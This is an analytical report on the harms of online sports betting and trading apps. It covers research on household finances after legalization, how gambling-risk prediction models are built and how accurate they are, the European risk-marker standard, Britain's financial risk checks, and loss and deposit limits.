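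The model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The low average in the Bet Less Bonus experiment suggests that most frequent bettors are closer to the first row than the last. But a system that sends prompts to whoever responds most will tend to select the people with the strongest impulses, so an average across all bettors may understate the problem among those selected. The example also leaves out a problem seen in the experiment. Participants foresaw roughly how much they would bet but not what the bets would cost them, so even a visit that went according to plan could be a mistake.

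### Household finances after legalization

States legalized online betting at different times, so researchers can compare changes in household finances after a state legalized it with changes over the same period in states that had not yet done so.

Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, studied bank and credit card transactions from 230,171 households between 2018 and 2023. After sports betting was legalized, households' net deposits into brokerage accounts fell by about 14% compared with households elsewhere. Spending on lotteries and other online gambling did not fall, and spending on restaurants and cable television rose. Credit card balances rose by about $368 more among financially constrained households than among others, and these households overdrew their bank accounts more often. The money for betting seems to have come partly out of savings, whereas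 we would expect betting to replace other entertainment if it were simply another form of it.

Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2026), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, used credit reports from about 7 million people. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points in states with any legal sports betting, and by about 12 points in states that added online betting to existing betting at physical venues. Bankruptcies, debts in collection and missed payments on credit cards and car loans also increased. In their April 2025 working paper, described in *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, they estimated that the likelihood of bankruptcy rose by about 10%. The effects emerged about two years after legalization and fell overwhelmingly on people who already had poor credit.

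The direction of these results has held up better than their size.

| Estimate | In earlier drafts | As published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in net investment after legalization | 14% | About 20% |
| Investment lost per $1 sent to a betting app | About $2, then just under $1 | About 20 cents |
| Fall in credit score from online betting | 2.75 points | About 12 points |

The $2 figure comes from Route Fifty's *Sports betting is soaking ‘financially constrained’ households* (2024), and the 20 cents from BYU's *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*, which also reports that the heaviest bettors cut their investment deposits by more than half. Nobody should rely on the early numbers, which are still in circulation, because the figure in the second row changed tenfold. The 12 points also look high. If 22% of adults bet online and nobody else's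 finances suffered, the average bettor's score would have had to fall by about 55 points. Economists at the New York Fed found that the median score fell by only one point in the three years after legalization, as quoted in *NY Fed Report Shows Dire Consequences Of Legal Sports Betting*. They also found that the overall delinquency rate rose by 0.31 percentage points. If that increase came entirely from the roughly 3.1% of people who took up betting, their delinquency rate rose by about 10 percentage points.

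This is moderately strong evidence that online betting strains some households' finances, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of personalization, because legalization brought apps, advertising, instant deposits, bets on the next play and personalized offers all at once. The bigger effect of online betting is equally consistent with personalization playing a large role and with the phone's convenience causing all the harm. To separate the two, researchers would need a change that affected only personalization, such as a state banning personalized offers while leaving the apps open.

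These studies also don't show how much of the strain customers would have knowingly accepted. Brown and colleagues point out that a household may choose to save less and have more fun. That explanation is more plausible for someone who puts $50 less into an index fund than for someone who goes bankrupt.

### Walker and Evans's criticism

In 2026 the economists Walker and Evans argued in *How Bad Sports Betting Research Can Lead to Bad Sports Betting Regulations* that much of the public debate relied on three working papers from 2024 with serious methodological problems. Dan Savickas of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, had summarized their objections in a column for The Blaze. One of the three papers concerned domestic violence, and his descriptions of the other two match the studies of savings and credit.

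Walker and Evans's best objection is that the savings study treats money sent to a betting app as lost, although some of it may still be in the account or staked on a bet that later wins. A TribLive commentary similarly objects that the researchers see deposits and withdrawals but not balances. This matters for any claim about how much people lost, and for the amount of investment lost per dollar deposited. It matters much less for the fall in brokerage deposits, which the researchers measured separately. Walker and Evans also object that the study mixes sports betting with online casino games. That is a problem when deciding whether to legalize sportsbooks, but less so when judging an app that sells both.

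They also argue that states legalize gambling when their economies are doing badly, so the distress comes first. Baker and colleagues tested this and found that local economic trends did not predict legalization, and that households in both groups of states had invested similarly beforehand. The column also mentions the pandemic, but that affected every state and could explain the results only if it hit the legalizing states differently around the time each one legalized. Another objection is that an illegal market already existed, but if people had merely moved their bets from offshore sites, their savings should not have fallen.

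Some critics consider the effects small. The Reason Foundation's *Legal gambling enhances sports integrity* calls the fall in credit scores a trivial 0.3%. But that figure is an average over everyone in a state, most of whom do not bet, so it can be tiny even if a few people are ruined. Likewise, the median bettor's modest stakes do not rule out serious harm to a minority of bettors.

The criticism justifies caution about the size of the effects and about policies based on draft papers, but it does not overturn the finding that finances got worse. Both papers have since appeared in journals, the *Journal of Financial Economics* and *Management Science*, with the revised estimates above.

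### Five standards and where they disagree

Researchers can judge harm by at least five standards: money lost, regret, departure from the user's own plan, financial distress and clinical symptoms. The worst cases count as harm by all of these standards, but many others count by only some of them.

| Case | Money lost | Regret | Departure from plan | Financial distress | Clinical symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
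| A surgeon loses $20,000 a year, as she budgeted, and enjoys it | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A man loses $600 a year and believes he breaks even | Yes | Only if he finds out | No | No | No |
| A student means to bet $20, loses $400 and misses the rent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A man often bets all night and lies about it, but is $2,000 ahead | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Likely |
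| A woman who meant to hold an index fund trades options on impulse and makes money | No | Perhaps not | Yes | No | No |

Money lost is the easiest kind of harm to measure, but the figure is also the easiest to misread. Dividing it by income helps. Wilbur's *Online gambling policy effects on tax revenue and irresponsible gambling* cites research in which the risk of harm rises with the share of income a person gambles. For trading apps, even losses relative to income are a poor guide, because a sensible investor can lose a fifth of her savings in a bad year, while a reckless one can double his in a good year. A better comparison is between the customer's result and what she would have had if she had kept her original investments.

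Regret is closer to customers' own view, but it depends on what they know and how their last bet turned out. Customers who mistakenly think they break even have no reason yet to regret betting. Brown and colleagues' experiment suggests a better question: how much would customers bet if they believed the true cost? An operator could ask a random sample of customers to forecast their losses, then compare the forecasts with the losses recorded in their accounts.

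A standard based on people's plans has to specify which plan counts. Brown and colleagues give priority to what people want in advance over what they want in the moment, though they acknowledge that some economists disagree. Someone who plans to leave a party at ten and stays until midnight has not necessarily made a mistake. Repeatedly breaking a plan, and wishing she could prevent it, is much better evidence of harm than breaking it once.

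Almost everyone would consider financial distress a serious harm. But as a measure, it appears late, has many causes besides betting and trading, and misses people with enough money to absorb their losses. Financial measures also leave out harm to relationships, which the Australian opt-out trial included by counting lost time with family, along with distress and debt.

Clinical symptoms identify severe cases, but estimates of their number vary widely. In a poll by the Siena Research Institute (2026), 15% of online sports bettors said they had called a helpline or sought other help for problem gambling. Since 22% of Americans bet online, that is about 3% of the population, three times the share in the industry handout, although asking for help is not a diagnosis. According to *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, calls to the national helpline rose by about 23% where online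 betting became legal, but betting ads carry the helpline's number and may have prompted some of the calls. Dolan (2026), in *Is legal online sports betting tied to rising anxiety and depression treatment?*, reports that an eight-year study of insurance records found a modest rise in outpatient mental health visits and in prescriptions for anxiety and depression. Ads are a less likely explanation for that rise.

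The choice of standard should depend on the decision. For judging whether personalized offers work against customers, the most suitable standard is whether the offers lead people to bet more than they would choose to if they knew the cost and could keep to their plans. By this standard, the losses of the man who thinks he breaks even count as harm, but the surgeon's do not. Distress and clinical symptoms are better for deciding when a company must step in, because doing so overrides what the customer is asking for at that moment. Of the five standards, only money lost appears directly in a company's own records. The others require asking customers, obtaining outside data or inferring harm from how people bet.

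## Predicting from account data who is at risk

An operator can't ask every customer about regret or distress each month, but it records every deposit and bet. A risk model uses those records to estimate how likely a customer is to have a gambling problem. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 40 published studies of such models. It also cites a review that identified 11 commercial models, and it reports that several regulators now require operators to detect risk from data.

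### How a risk model is built

Developers first choose a label, the fact the model learns to predict, such as a PGSI score of 8 or more. They need both the label and the account records for a sample of customers.

They then compute markers of harm for each customer. These are patterns in account data that developers take as signs of harmful gambling, such as rising deposits or chasing losses. A typical marker is the number of deposits per day of play over the past 30 days. Some models use fewer than 10 markers and others more than 100.

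During training, an algorithm searches for the combination of markers that best separates customers with the label from everyone else. The simplest common method, logistic regression, gives each marker a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. More complex methods can also learn that one marker matters more when another is present. Developers should test the model on customers left out of training, because it can fit chance patterns in its training data that don't recur.

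The model gives each customer a risk score and flags those who score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity (the share of at-risk customers the model flags) but lowers specificity (the share of other customers it does not flag). AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the model scores a random at-risk customer above a random one who is not at risk.

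### Choosing a label

Self-exclusion is a convenient label for at-risk customers because operators already have a list of who has self-excluded. These customers have asked the operator to block their accounts for a set period. Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, examined 7,732 British customers of the betting site Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months. Half had registered less than a week before doing so, and 19% had less than a day of gambling activity. Another 141 customers had closed their accounts after telling the company they were addicted. On average, they had spent three to thirteen times as much as the self-excluders, depending on how long the self-excluders had been customers. Catania worked for Unibet's owner, but the finding does not favor the industry, which often uses this label. The paper also cites a study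 in which 26% of self-excluders said they were just annoyed with the operator.

Self-exclusion also misses people who never seek help. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* reports that frequent use of safety tools, including earlier self-exclusions, was associated with future self-exclusion. A model trained to predict self-exclusion therefore partly identifies people inclined to use such tools, and it may give a low risk score to someone who is losing heavily but has never used them.

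Account closure is a clearer label than self-exclusion when the customer gives addiction as the reason, but Unibet had only 141 such closures in 17 months. Closures without a stated reason are as ambiguous as self-exclusions.

When staff decide whether to restrict an account, they can use information that betting records lack, such as a desperate message to customer service. But they mostly judge accounts that an existing system has flagged. A model trained on their decisions will tend to miss the same people that system misses, and if staff hesitate to restrict VIPs, the model will also underestimate VIPs' risk.

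A PGSI score is usually the best of these labels because it is based on direct questions about harm and covers people who have not sought help. Its main weakness is that the answers can be unreliable. In *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) discarded 519 of 2,130 responses because the customers had answered all nine questions in under a minute. People who take longer but still hide a problem remain in the data as false negatives. The survey also covers twelve months, while many models use thirty days of betting, so a customer who reports harm from the spring may show no sign of it in betting data from the autumn.

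### The study of two Australian betting sites

Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, used the PGSI as their label. They surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian sites and matched the answers to account data from the operators. They trained five types of model on data from the thirty days before the survey, then compared the results with those from six months of data, which they had for 1,349 customers.

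Using account data alone, the model had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75, which means it ranked a problem gambler above a customer without a gambling problem about three times in four. Six months of data did no better than thirty days, so an operator could start scoring customers about a month after they join. Older behavior may still be informative, because totals and averages over six months can hide a sudden change.

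The most useful account variables were age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet. Net loss was not among them. Auer and Griffiths likewise found that adding monetary measures to a model based on behavior and demographics did not significantly improve it. An operator that looks only for the customers who lose the most will miss people who have problems with smaller losses.

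Adding a survey question about customers' satisfaction with their gambling raised the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.837. Asking how many betting accounts they held raised it only to 0.758 on its own, and adding both questions raised it to 0.850. These figures come from the researchers' summary, which the University of Sydney published under the same title. The gain from the satisfaction question is probably smaller in practice. Customers answered it in the same survey as the PGSI, which asks about guilt, so feeling bad about gambling that day would affect both sets of answers. Some customers will also report higher satisfaction if they know that a low answer could lose them their bonuses.

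The models in the summary correctly flagged 65–76% of problem gamblers (sensitivity) and correctly left 71–84% of the others unflagged (specificity). Between 33% and 50% of flags were right. These figures imply that roughly 18% of the sample were problem gamblers. That is high for a betting site's whole customer base, where a smaller share of flags would be right. The study is still fairly strong evidence that ordinary account data contain information about problem gambling. A grant funded by Bally's, a casino company, paid for part of the study.

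### Other models and their accuracy claims

Three other models used a PGSI score of 8 or more as their label. Murch and colleagues built one for the website of Quebec's provincial gambling operator. Perrot and colleagues built another for French customers who bet on poker, horse races and sports. Auer and Griffiths built the third for a North American site and excluded customers who only played lotteries.

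| Model | Customers | AUROC | Problem gamblers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, account data only | 1,470 | 0.74–0.75 | 65–76%, including models with survey answers |
| Quebec | 9,145 | 0.84 | 82% |
| France, games with some skill | 8,172 | 0.72–0.82 | 85% |
| North America | 963 | 0.79 | 52% |

Auer and Griffiths, who summarize the other two, suspect that inactive customers make the Quebec figure look better. Anyone who had bet even once in the previous twelve months could take part, and such a person is easy to tell from a heavy gambler. Auer works for Neccton, a vendor in this field, but the objection is sound. The test of his own model included only about 190 people, of whom perhaps 34 were problem gamblers, so identifying one more or one fewer of them changes the share found by about three percentage points.

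The French model correctly classified 85% of problem gamblers but only 12% of people in its moderate-risk group, who scored 5 to 7. This is a serious weakness for an operator that wants to step in early, because the model is worst at identifying people whose problems may still be growing.

Companies advertise higher figures. Ghaharian and colleagues list vendors and operators that claim accuracy above 80%, of 87% and above 90%. But accuracy is the share of all customers classified correctly, so if 10% of customers have a problem, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. One of Auer and Griffiths' models was 83% accurate and found 3% of problem gamblers, while another was 67% accurate and found 52%. A buyer learns more from how many at-risk customers a model finds at the threshold in use and what share of its flags are correct.

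The buyer should also test the model on its own customers. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* reports that models worked reasonably well across operators and countries, but Ghaharian and colleagues cite evidence that they transfer poorly between brands, and there are no shared test data to resolve the disagreement.

### The European standard

In 2022 the European Gaming and Betting Association (EGBA), a trade body for operators, proposed a common list of markers to the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom. They approved the standard, EN 18144, in October 2025.

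CEN's *Online gambling* sets out nine markers as a minimum:

- volume of stakes
- speed of play
- deposits
- cancelled withdrawals
- contact that the customer starts
- time spent gambling
- range of products used
- use of safety tools, such as deposit limits
- losses

Operators must compare each customer with other customers and with their own past behavior. They must also consider risk markers together, either by adding up points for each marker or by entering them all into a machine-learning model.

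Chasing losses is missing from the list, although it is one of the best-known signs of problem gambling. In a 2024 draft, CEN explained that experts had no agreed definition of chasing and that it would presumably show up in combinations of the other markers. This is reasonable for a model that can learn such combinations, but an operator using a simple points system would have to define chasing itself.

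More importantly, the standard sets no thresholds and recommends no responses, so an operator could follow it while flagging almost nobody and doing nothing for the people it flagged. CEN acknowledges that compliance alone does not ensure a good policy. The standard's main value may be legal, because regulators can require operators to follow it, and an operator that has adopted it cannot easily claim later that it never looked at the data.

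National bodies had until May 2026 to adopt the text. SBC News' *Landmark EGBA player safety initiative comes to fruition* (2026) reported the release of the final version at the start of June. The standard remains voluntary. EGBA says its members already apply "many aspects of the standard" but does not specify which. No one appears to have published a test of whether the standard improves detection.

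### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an operator has 10,000 customers and 500 of them, or 5%, are at risk. A model with an AUROC near 0.75 can reach about 70% sensitivity at 67% specificity. It would flag 350 of the 500 at-risk customers, but also 3,135 of the other 9,500. About one in ten of the 3,485 flagged customers would actually be at risk.

Only one in 20 of the operator's customers is at risk, so even a modest error rate among the others makes most flags wrong. The flag is still informative, because about 10% of flagged customers are at risk, compared with 2.3% of unflagged customers.

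A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more people who are at risk. The figures below assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores only approximate.

| Specificity | At-risk customers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right | At-risk customers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 350 | 3,135 | 10% | 150 |
| 95% | 122 | 475 | 20% | 378 |
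| 99% | 42 | 95 | 31% | 458 |

On these assumptions, even if an operator flags only the most extreme 1.4% of its customers, two-thirds of the customers it flags are not at risk, and it misses more than nine in ten of those who are.

A better model helps only modestly. With an AUROC of 0.85, the best Australian result with survey answers, the operator could still find 350 people while wrongly flagging about 1,640, so 18% of its flags would be right. The type of gambling can matter more. Ghaharian and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of people who play online casino games or slots are problem gamblers. At that rate, 29% of the original model's flags would be right.

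### What an operator can do with a flag

Withholding a bonus is a proportionate response even though only one in ten flagged customers is at risk. If the bonus is an $8 credit, the 3,485 flagged customers miss out on about $27,900 in total, or $80 for each one who is at risk. Sparing someone with a gambling problem a prompt to bet could easily be worth that much. The true cost is probably lower, because customers chosen by an uplift model tend to save money when they miss an offer.

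According to InGame, Australian researchers found that tax refunds raised average bets among customers whom the platforms' own algorithms had already identified as at risk, but did not cause more people to start betting. Refunds differ from bonuses, which come with a message from a bookmaker, but the result suggests that people with high risk scores bet more when they have extra money to spend. This is a further reason to be careful about giving them betting credit.

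An operator can also justify sending a flagged customer a summary of her recent spending. Wheaton, Collard and Nairn (2024), in *Innovation, transition, change*, reviewed 142 academic papers and found that personalized feedback reduced the time and money people spent gambling, with the largest effects from phone calls and emails. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and their funding came indirectly from industry donations. A wrongly flagged customer loses little more than a minute reading the feedback, as long as the message doesn't tell her she has a problem.

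Before closing an account, an operator should have evidence that does not come from the model, such as the customer's own statement that she cannot stop, or proof that she is betting borrowed money. A flag can justify having an employee look for that evidence. If the operator in the example closed every flagged account, it would shut out nine people for each one it meant to protect, and some of them would move to a less careful company. The University of Sydney summary advises operators to use scores to guide support, not to label customers as problem gamblers.

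### Whether prediction is good enough to use

Models in four markets have done far better than chance at identifying people who reported gambling problems in survey answers that the companies did not control. *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models* (Murch, Kairouz and French, 2023) tested the Quebec model on 11,258 customers two and a half years after its first test and found that it still performed adequately. DraftKings, which shelved its attempts at such models, said that prediction of problem gambling "wasn't evidence-based", but this is wrong as a general claim.

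Risk scores cannot support severe action by themselves, and good prediction doesn't prove that customers benefit. Ghaharian and colleagues consider it largely unanswered whether these systems are effective, and even a perfect model would achieve nothing if the operator ignored it. That is a reason to test responses to the scores, but a weak reason to keep sending bonuses to the people with the highest ones.

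DraftKings also said its existing system was better. The company could check this by having each method flag the same number of people from the same group of customers, then surveying those people to compare how many in each set report gambling problems.

Some at-risk customers can be identified without a model. The UK Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million in March 2025, partly for failing to recognize that a customer who had staked £23,674 in 13 days might be at risk. A single rule about daily stakes would have flagged that account. Customers whose stakes look ordinary are harder to identify, and British regulators have found high-risk players at every level of staking.

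Operators also have a commercial reason to use prediction. Szoke (2024), in a poster on predicting self-exclusion at the British betting brands Ladbrokes and Coral, writes that it can help the company protect high-risk players early and stabilize long-term revenue, because customers spend more sustainably. Protecting customers often protects revenue too, since a customer who goes broke stops betting, but the two aims conflict when a customer would be better off quitting. An operator that judges its interventions by the revenue it retains will prefer a message that gets this customer to slow down over one that helps her quit.

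### How risk scores fail in use

The score covers only what a customer does with one company, and many bettors use several. Someone who loses $300 a month at each of four companies loses $1,200 a month in total, but each company sees a fairly ordinary customer. Asking customers how many accounts they held barely improved the Australian model, probably because the answer doesn't show what they did in those accounts. Operators could see a customer's total losses only if they shared data or if someone used bank records. Even then, they would know little about the customer's income, debts or state of mind.

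An operator may choose its threshold according to how much staff time it has for reviews. If a review takes 15 minutes, going through the 3,485 flags in the example takes about 870 hours, or about 22 weeks for one employee. The 137 flags at 99% specificity take 34 hours. A manager with one reviewer therefore has good reason to prefer the stricter threshold, even though it finds 42 people at risk instead of 350. Operators publish too little about their systems for outsiders to know how often this happens. They can avoid the problem by using two thresholds, a low one for automatic responses such as withholding a bonus and a high one for human review.

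Alerts are easier to count than results, but an operator can double its alerts by lowering the threshold, whether or not anyone's gambling improves. A better test would compare customers just above the threshold with those just below it, who are alike except that only the first group gets the response. If net losses and PGSI scores three months later are the same in both groups, the response isn't working, at least for people near the threshold.

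Behavior also changes over time. When Murch and colleagues retested the Quebec model, the distributions of its inputs had shifted, and so had its sensitivity and specificity at the old thresholds. Setting new thresholds restored the earlier performance. The model correctly identified about 82% of higher-risk users in both 2019 and 2022, and 72% of the others in 2019 and 74% in 2022. However, an operator can make the same correction only if it periodically surveys a new sample of customers, because account data can show that deposits have risen but not whether more people are in trouble. *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026), a review mostly about finding illegal gambling sites, also lists such drift as a recurrent limitation and recommends regular recalibration.

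A risk model can become less accurate after retraining if the interventions it prompted worked. Suppose an operator contacts everyone who makes more than five deposits a day, and half of them recover as a result. If the operator then retrains the model on these outcomes, it will underestimate the risk of frequent deposits for customers who aren't contacted. To avoid this, the operator needs to record who received which response and account for it in training.

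Customers may also learn to avoid the markers. A customer who knows that frequent deposits will prompt a phone call can make one large deposit instead, which makes them appear to be at lower risk but may increase their losses. Removing a marker can sometimes protect people. An operator that stops letting customers cancel withdrawals can no longer use cancellations as a sign of trouble, but the change makes it harder for customers to gamble away money they had decided to keep.

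### Trading accounts

No published model appears to predict compulsive trading from a broker's records and test the predictions against a survey, and the European standard covers only online gambling. There are signs that some traders are at risk. Auer and Griffiths cite an analysis that puts problem gambling at 8.1% to 8.9% among people who take part in any of several activities, including gambling on financial markets. But most brokerage customers probably don't think of themselves as gambling on markets, so the figure may not describe them.

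A broker could follow the same steps as a betting operator. It could give a sample of customers the reworded PGSI that the FCA used in its experiment, then look for patterns in their accounts. The hardest step would be deciding which customers to label as at risk, because the reworded survey has no accepted cut-off.

Some betting markers would also be misleading at a broker. Rising deposits are a warning sign at a casino, but at a broker they often mean that someone has started saving for retirement. A large loss may reflect a falling market. More promising markers are deposits made within hours of a loss, position sizes that grow after losing trades, and a rapid shift into options or high leverage. Event contracts on sports are the best place to start because they work much like sports bets, and the broker already has the records to compute most of the nine European markers.

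## Using spending thresholds, limits and safety tools as measures

A risk model needs survey answers from many customers before it can score anyone. Regulators and companies often use simpler figures, such as how many customers deposit more than a fixed amount, or how many have set a limit on their own deposits. Any operator can get these from its account records. But a spending threshold is the same for every customer, whatever they can afford, and a count of deposit limits doesn't show whether anyone lost less.

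### Britain's two financial checks

The Gambling Commission, the regulator for Great Britain, has tried to make spending thresholds more useful by adding information about customers' finances. Its thresholds apply to net deposits, which are deposits minus withdrawals over a set period. Net deposits differ from net loss only by the change in the account balance.

Since August 2024, online operators have had to run a financial vulnerability check on customers whose net deposits reach a threshold. The operators search public records for serious money problems, such as a bankruptcy or a court judgment over an unpaid debt. The threshold started at £500 in 30 days and later fell to £150.

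*Financial vulnerability checks* (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026) uses data from operators that serve about 90% of British customers. While the deposit threshold for checks was £500, operators checked an average of 7% of their active accounts over three months. More than a third of operators ran checks before customers reached the threshold, so fewer than 7% may have deposited £500. Most operators found the results useful, but Webster and Sutcliffe give no figures on whether customers with money problems went on to lose less.

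The second check, the financial risk assessment, is for customers who spend much more. Credit reference agencies, which hold the payment records that lenders use, would tell the operator whether a customer has defaults, multiple or significant arrears, or a debt management plan. The final two rows below come from the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026).

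| Check | Net deposits, age 25 and over | Net deposits, under 25 | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability check | £500 in 30 days, now £150 | Same | 7% at the £500 stage |
| Risk assessment, first stage | £5,000 in 24 hours | £2,500 in 24 hours | Under 0.5% |
| Risk assessment, final stage | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days | Under 3% |

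The Commission began a pilot of the risk assessments with a group of the largest online operators in September 2024. It found that agencies could assess 97% of customers above the thresholds without asking them for documents, compared with the 80% the government had predicted in 2023. If under 3% of accounts need an assessment, fewer than one account in 1,000 would need one that agencies couldn't complete without asking the customer for documents.

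The pilot tested the data, and the Gambling Commission says it did not affect any customers. The operators checked how many people the agencies could assess, how quickly, and whether the results were meaningful. The pilot therefore cannot show whether the assessments reduce harm.

It did show that high spenders are more likely to be in financial trouble. They were two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year, and two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan. These ratios support looking at high spenders' finances, but they don't make high spending a good measure of distress. If 3% of the population had a recent default and high spenders were three times as likely to have one, 91% of high spenders would still have no recent default. The ratios also don't establish that gambling caused the debts.

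On July 7, 2026, the Commission decided to introduce the assessments in stages, starting with the largest operators. At first, it will not take action against an operator for failing to respond to a bad result, although the operator's existing duties still apply. According to a summary of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026), the Commission promised to publish its full evidence and methodology in the autumn. Tupikova (2026) reported on November 17 in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* that the Commission had named the groups working on the assessments and would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

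### Objections to the checks

A fixed threshold is the same for a surgeon and a student, but under the British plan, exceeding it only triggers a check of credit records, so a surgeon who pays her bills should have no trouble. The Commission also expects the assessments to replace many of the document checks that operators already do and customers dislike. False alarms are more likely with the vulnerability checks, because a court judgment can concern a small or disputed bill. Webster and Sutcliffe remind operators that they don't have to freeze an account over a single judgment.

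The thresholds are less useful for people with little money. A 30-year-old could deposit a net £990 every 30 days, which is £2,970 over 90 days and about £12,000 a year, without reaching the final thresholds for a risk assessment. She would get a vulnerability check, but that check cannot detect ordinary arrears, so she would probably pass if she had fallen behind on her credit cards but no lender had taken her to court.

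Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, replies that credit data are sensitive, so operators should see them only when a customer spends a lot. She adds that operators must watch for other signs of harm in all their customers. This is a reasonable defense of using the thresholds to limit whose credit data operators see. It also means nobody should use the number of customers above the thresholds to estimate how many are being harmed.

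People who spread their spending across several operators can also stay below the thresholds. The Gambling Commission used bank data to model this for an earlier version of the risk assessment. When it combined each person's spending across all operators, 13% more people exceeded at least one threshold than when it counted each operator separately. The increase was 5% for the threshold of £1,000 in a day and 20% for £2,000 in 90 days.

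Privacy is another concern, because credit data would be valuable for marketing. Rhodes says the rules will forbid any commercial use and that the Commission has strong powers to punish breaches. But a customer whose offers change cannot tell whether her credit record was the reason, so the Commission would have to inspect the targeting systems. Some operators also told the Commission that vulnerability checks gave them credit data, which those checks are not allowed to include. Webster and Sutcliffe think the people completing the forms had probably misunderstood what data the checks provided.

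Critics also fear that checks will drive customers to unlicensed sites. Rhodes points out that the industry makes the same complaint about today's document checks, which the assessments should reduce. The evidence for and against this fear is weak. Most operators noticed no unintended consequences from vulnerability checks, but operators can't see where customers go after they leave.

Evans (2026), in *Data inconsistences and 'self-harm on an immense scale'*, reported the industry's hostile reaction the day after the July decision. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026), described the pilot as "beset by unresolved issues" and questioned whether the plan was proportionate. One issue is that credit agencies don't always hold the same information about a person. Rhodes says that when they differ, the most likely reason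 is that one agency has understated the person's difficulties or updates its records on a different schedule. If so, the assessments will miss people in trouble more often than they wrongly flag people who are not. That should reassure customers who fear being flagged unfairly, but it makes the assessments less protective.

### Compulsory loss limits

The British checks leave the operator to decide what to do next. A compulsory loss limit stops customers from losing more than a set amount, whatever their finances. In 2016 Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, limited each customer's total losses to 20,000 kroner a month (about $2,400 at the time). Customers could choose a lower limit but not a higher one.

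National surveys found that problem gambling in Norway rose between 2015 and 2019 and then fell back by 2022. This trend is poor evidence of whether the limit worked, because other rules changed in those years and Norwegians could still gamble on foreign sites. The limit also let a customer lose nearly $29,000 a year, so it protected people from extreme losses but did little for someone who would be ruined by losing $500 a month.

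A stricter limit would cost operators much more. This table gives simulated estimates for several caps from *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, assuming that the operator keeps 7.5% of stakes.

| Share of active bettors above the cap | Yearly cap on losses | Revenue the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $7,064 | 2.4% |
| 1% | $2,153 | 11.7% |
| 5% | $736 | 30.1% |
| 10% | $392 | 43.9% |

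In the simulation, the heaviest 1% of bettors supply 24.1% of revenue without a cap. If each of them can lose only $2,153, they supply about 12.4% of the original total, and the operator's revenue falls by 11.7%, or roughly $2,000 a year for each capped bettor. The bettors keep this money unless they lose it elsewhere.

In the simulation, nobody changes how they bet in response to the cap, and frequent bettors stake no more per bet than occasional ones. If frequent bettors do stake more, revenue will be more concentrated and the cap will cost operators more. Revenue at one major American sportsbook was reportedly far more concentrated than in the simulation, so a cap on its heaviest 1% could remove much more than 12% of revenue. These figures help explain why operators resist low limits, but they don't show how much of the lost revenue came from people who were being harmed.

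### Deposit limits

Most operators let customers set their own limits, but few customers do. The Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 8% of customers use gambling management tools such as financial limits. The report summarizes four years of work at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. Settlements between gambling companies and the regulator funded the work.

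Before that program began, the team ran a trial with the bookmaker bet365, comparing its usual deposit limit page with two alternatives. Removing high suggested amounts from view lowered the limits customers chose by about 45%. People tend to pick a number near the ones they are shown, which psychologists call anchoring. But the 45% is a drop in the limits, not in spending. A customer who deposits £200 a month, for example, could continue to do so whether their monthly limit was £1,000 or £550.

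In a randomized trial, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) prompted some new customers of an online gambling site, but not others, to set a deposit limit of any size, and measured both groups' losses. The prompts led more people to set limits but did not significantly change net losses, so a company that reported only the number of limits would have counted the prompts as a success.

Banks can offer limits that cover gambling with many companies at once. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) reports a trial with 9,701 customers of Danske Bank in the UK who had spent at least £150 on gambling in 30 days. One group got an app message about the bank's free spending limits and gambling blocks, another got a message asking them to estimate how much they spent, and a control group got no message.

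Of the customers who got a message, 64% opened it. But only 1.1% of customers sent the first message and 0.8% of those sent the second set up a tool, compared with 1.0% of the control group. Over 11 weeks, weekly gambling deposits were 1.2% lower with the first message and 3.0% lower with the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The results give less confidence in a real effect than the team suggests. The team says they point in a consistent direction and reports slight increases in tool use with both messages, but its own figures show a decrease with the second. If the fall in deposits was real, the tools can't have been the main reason, because almost nobody used them. The second message may have made people think about their spending, but a larger trial would have to confirm this. The team is more persuasive in suggesting that customers should be able to set up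 the tools in the app without contacting staff.

### Time-outs and self-exclusion

A time-out or self-exclusion blocks the whole account, whereas a deposit limit can be set too high to have any effect. In a Behavioural Insights Team experiment on banking tools, people at higher risk benefited more when the bank offered only a complete block on gambling payments, while people at lower risk did better with a choice between a block and a spending limit.

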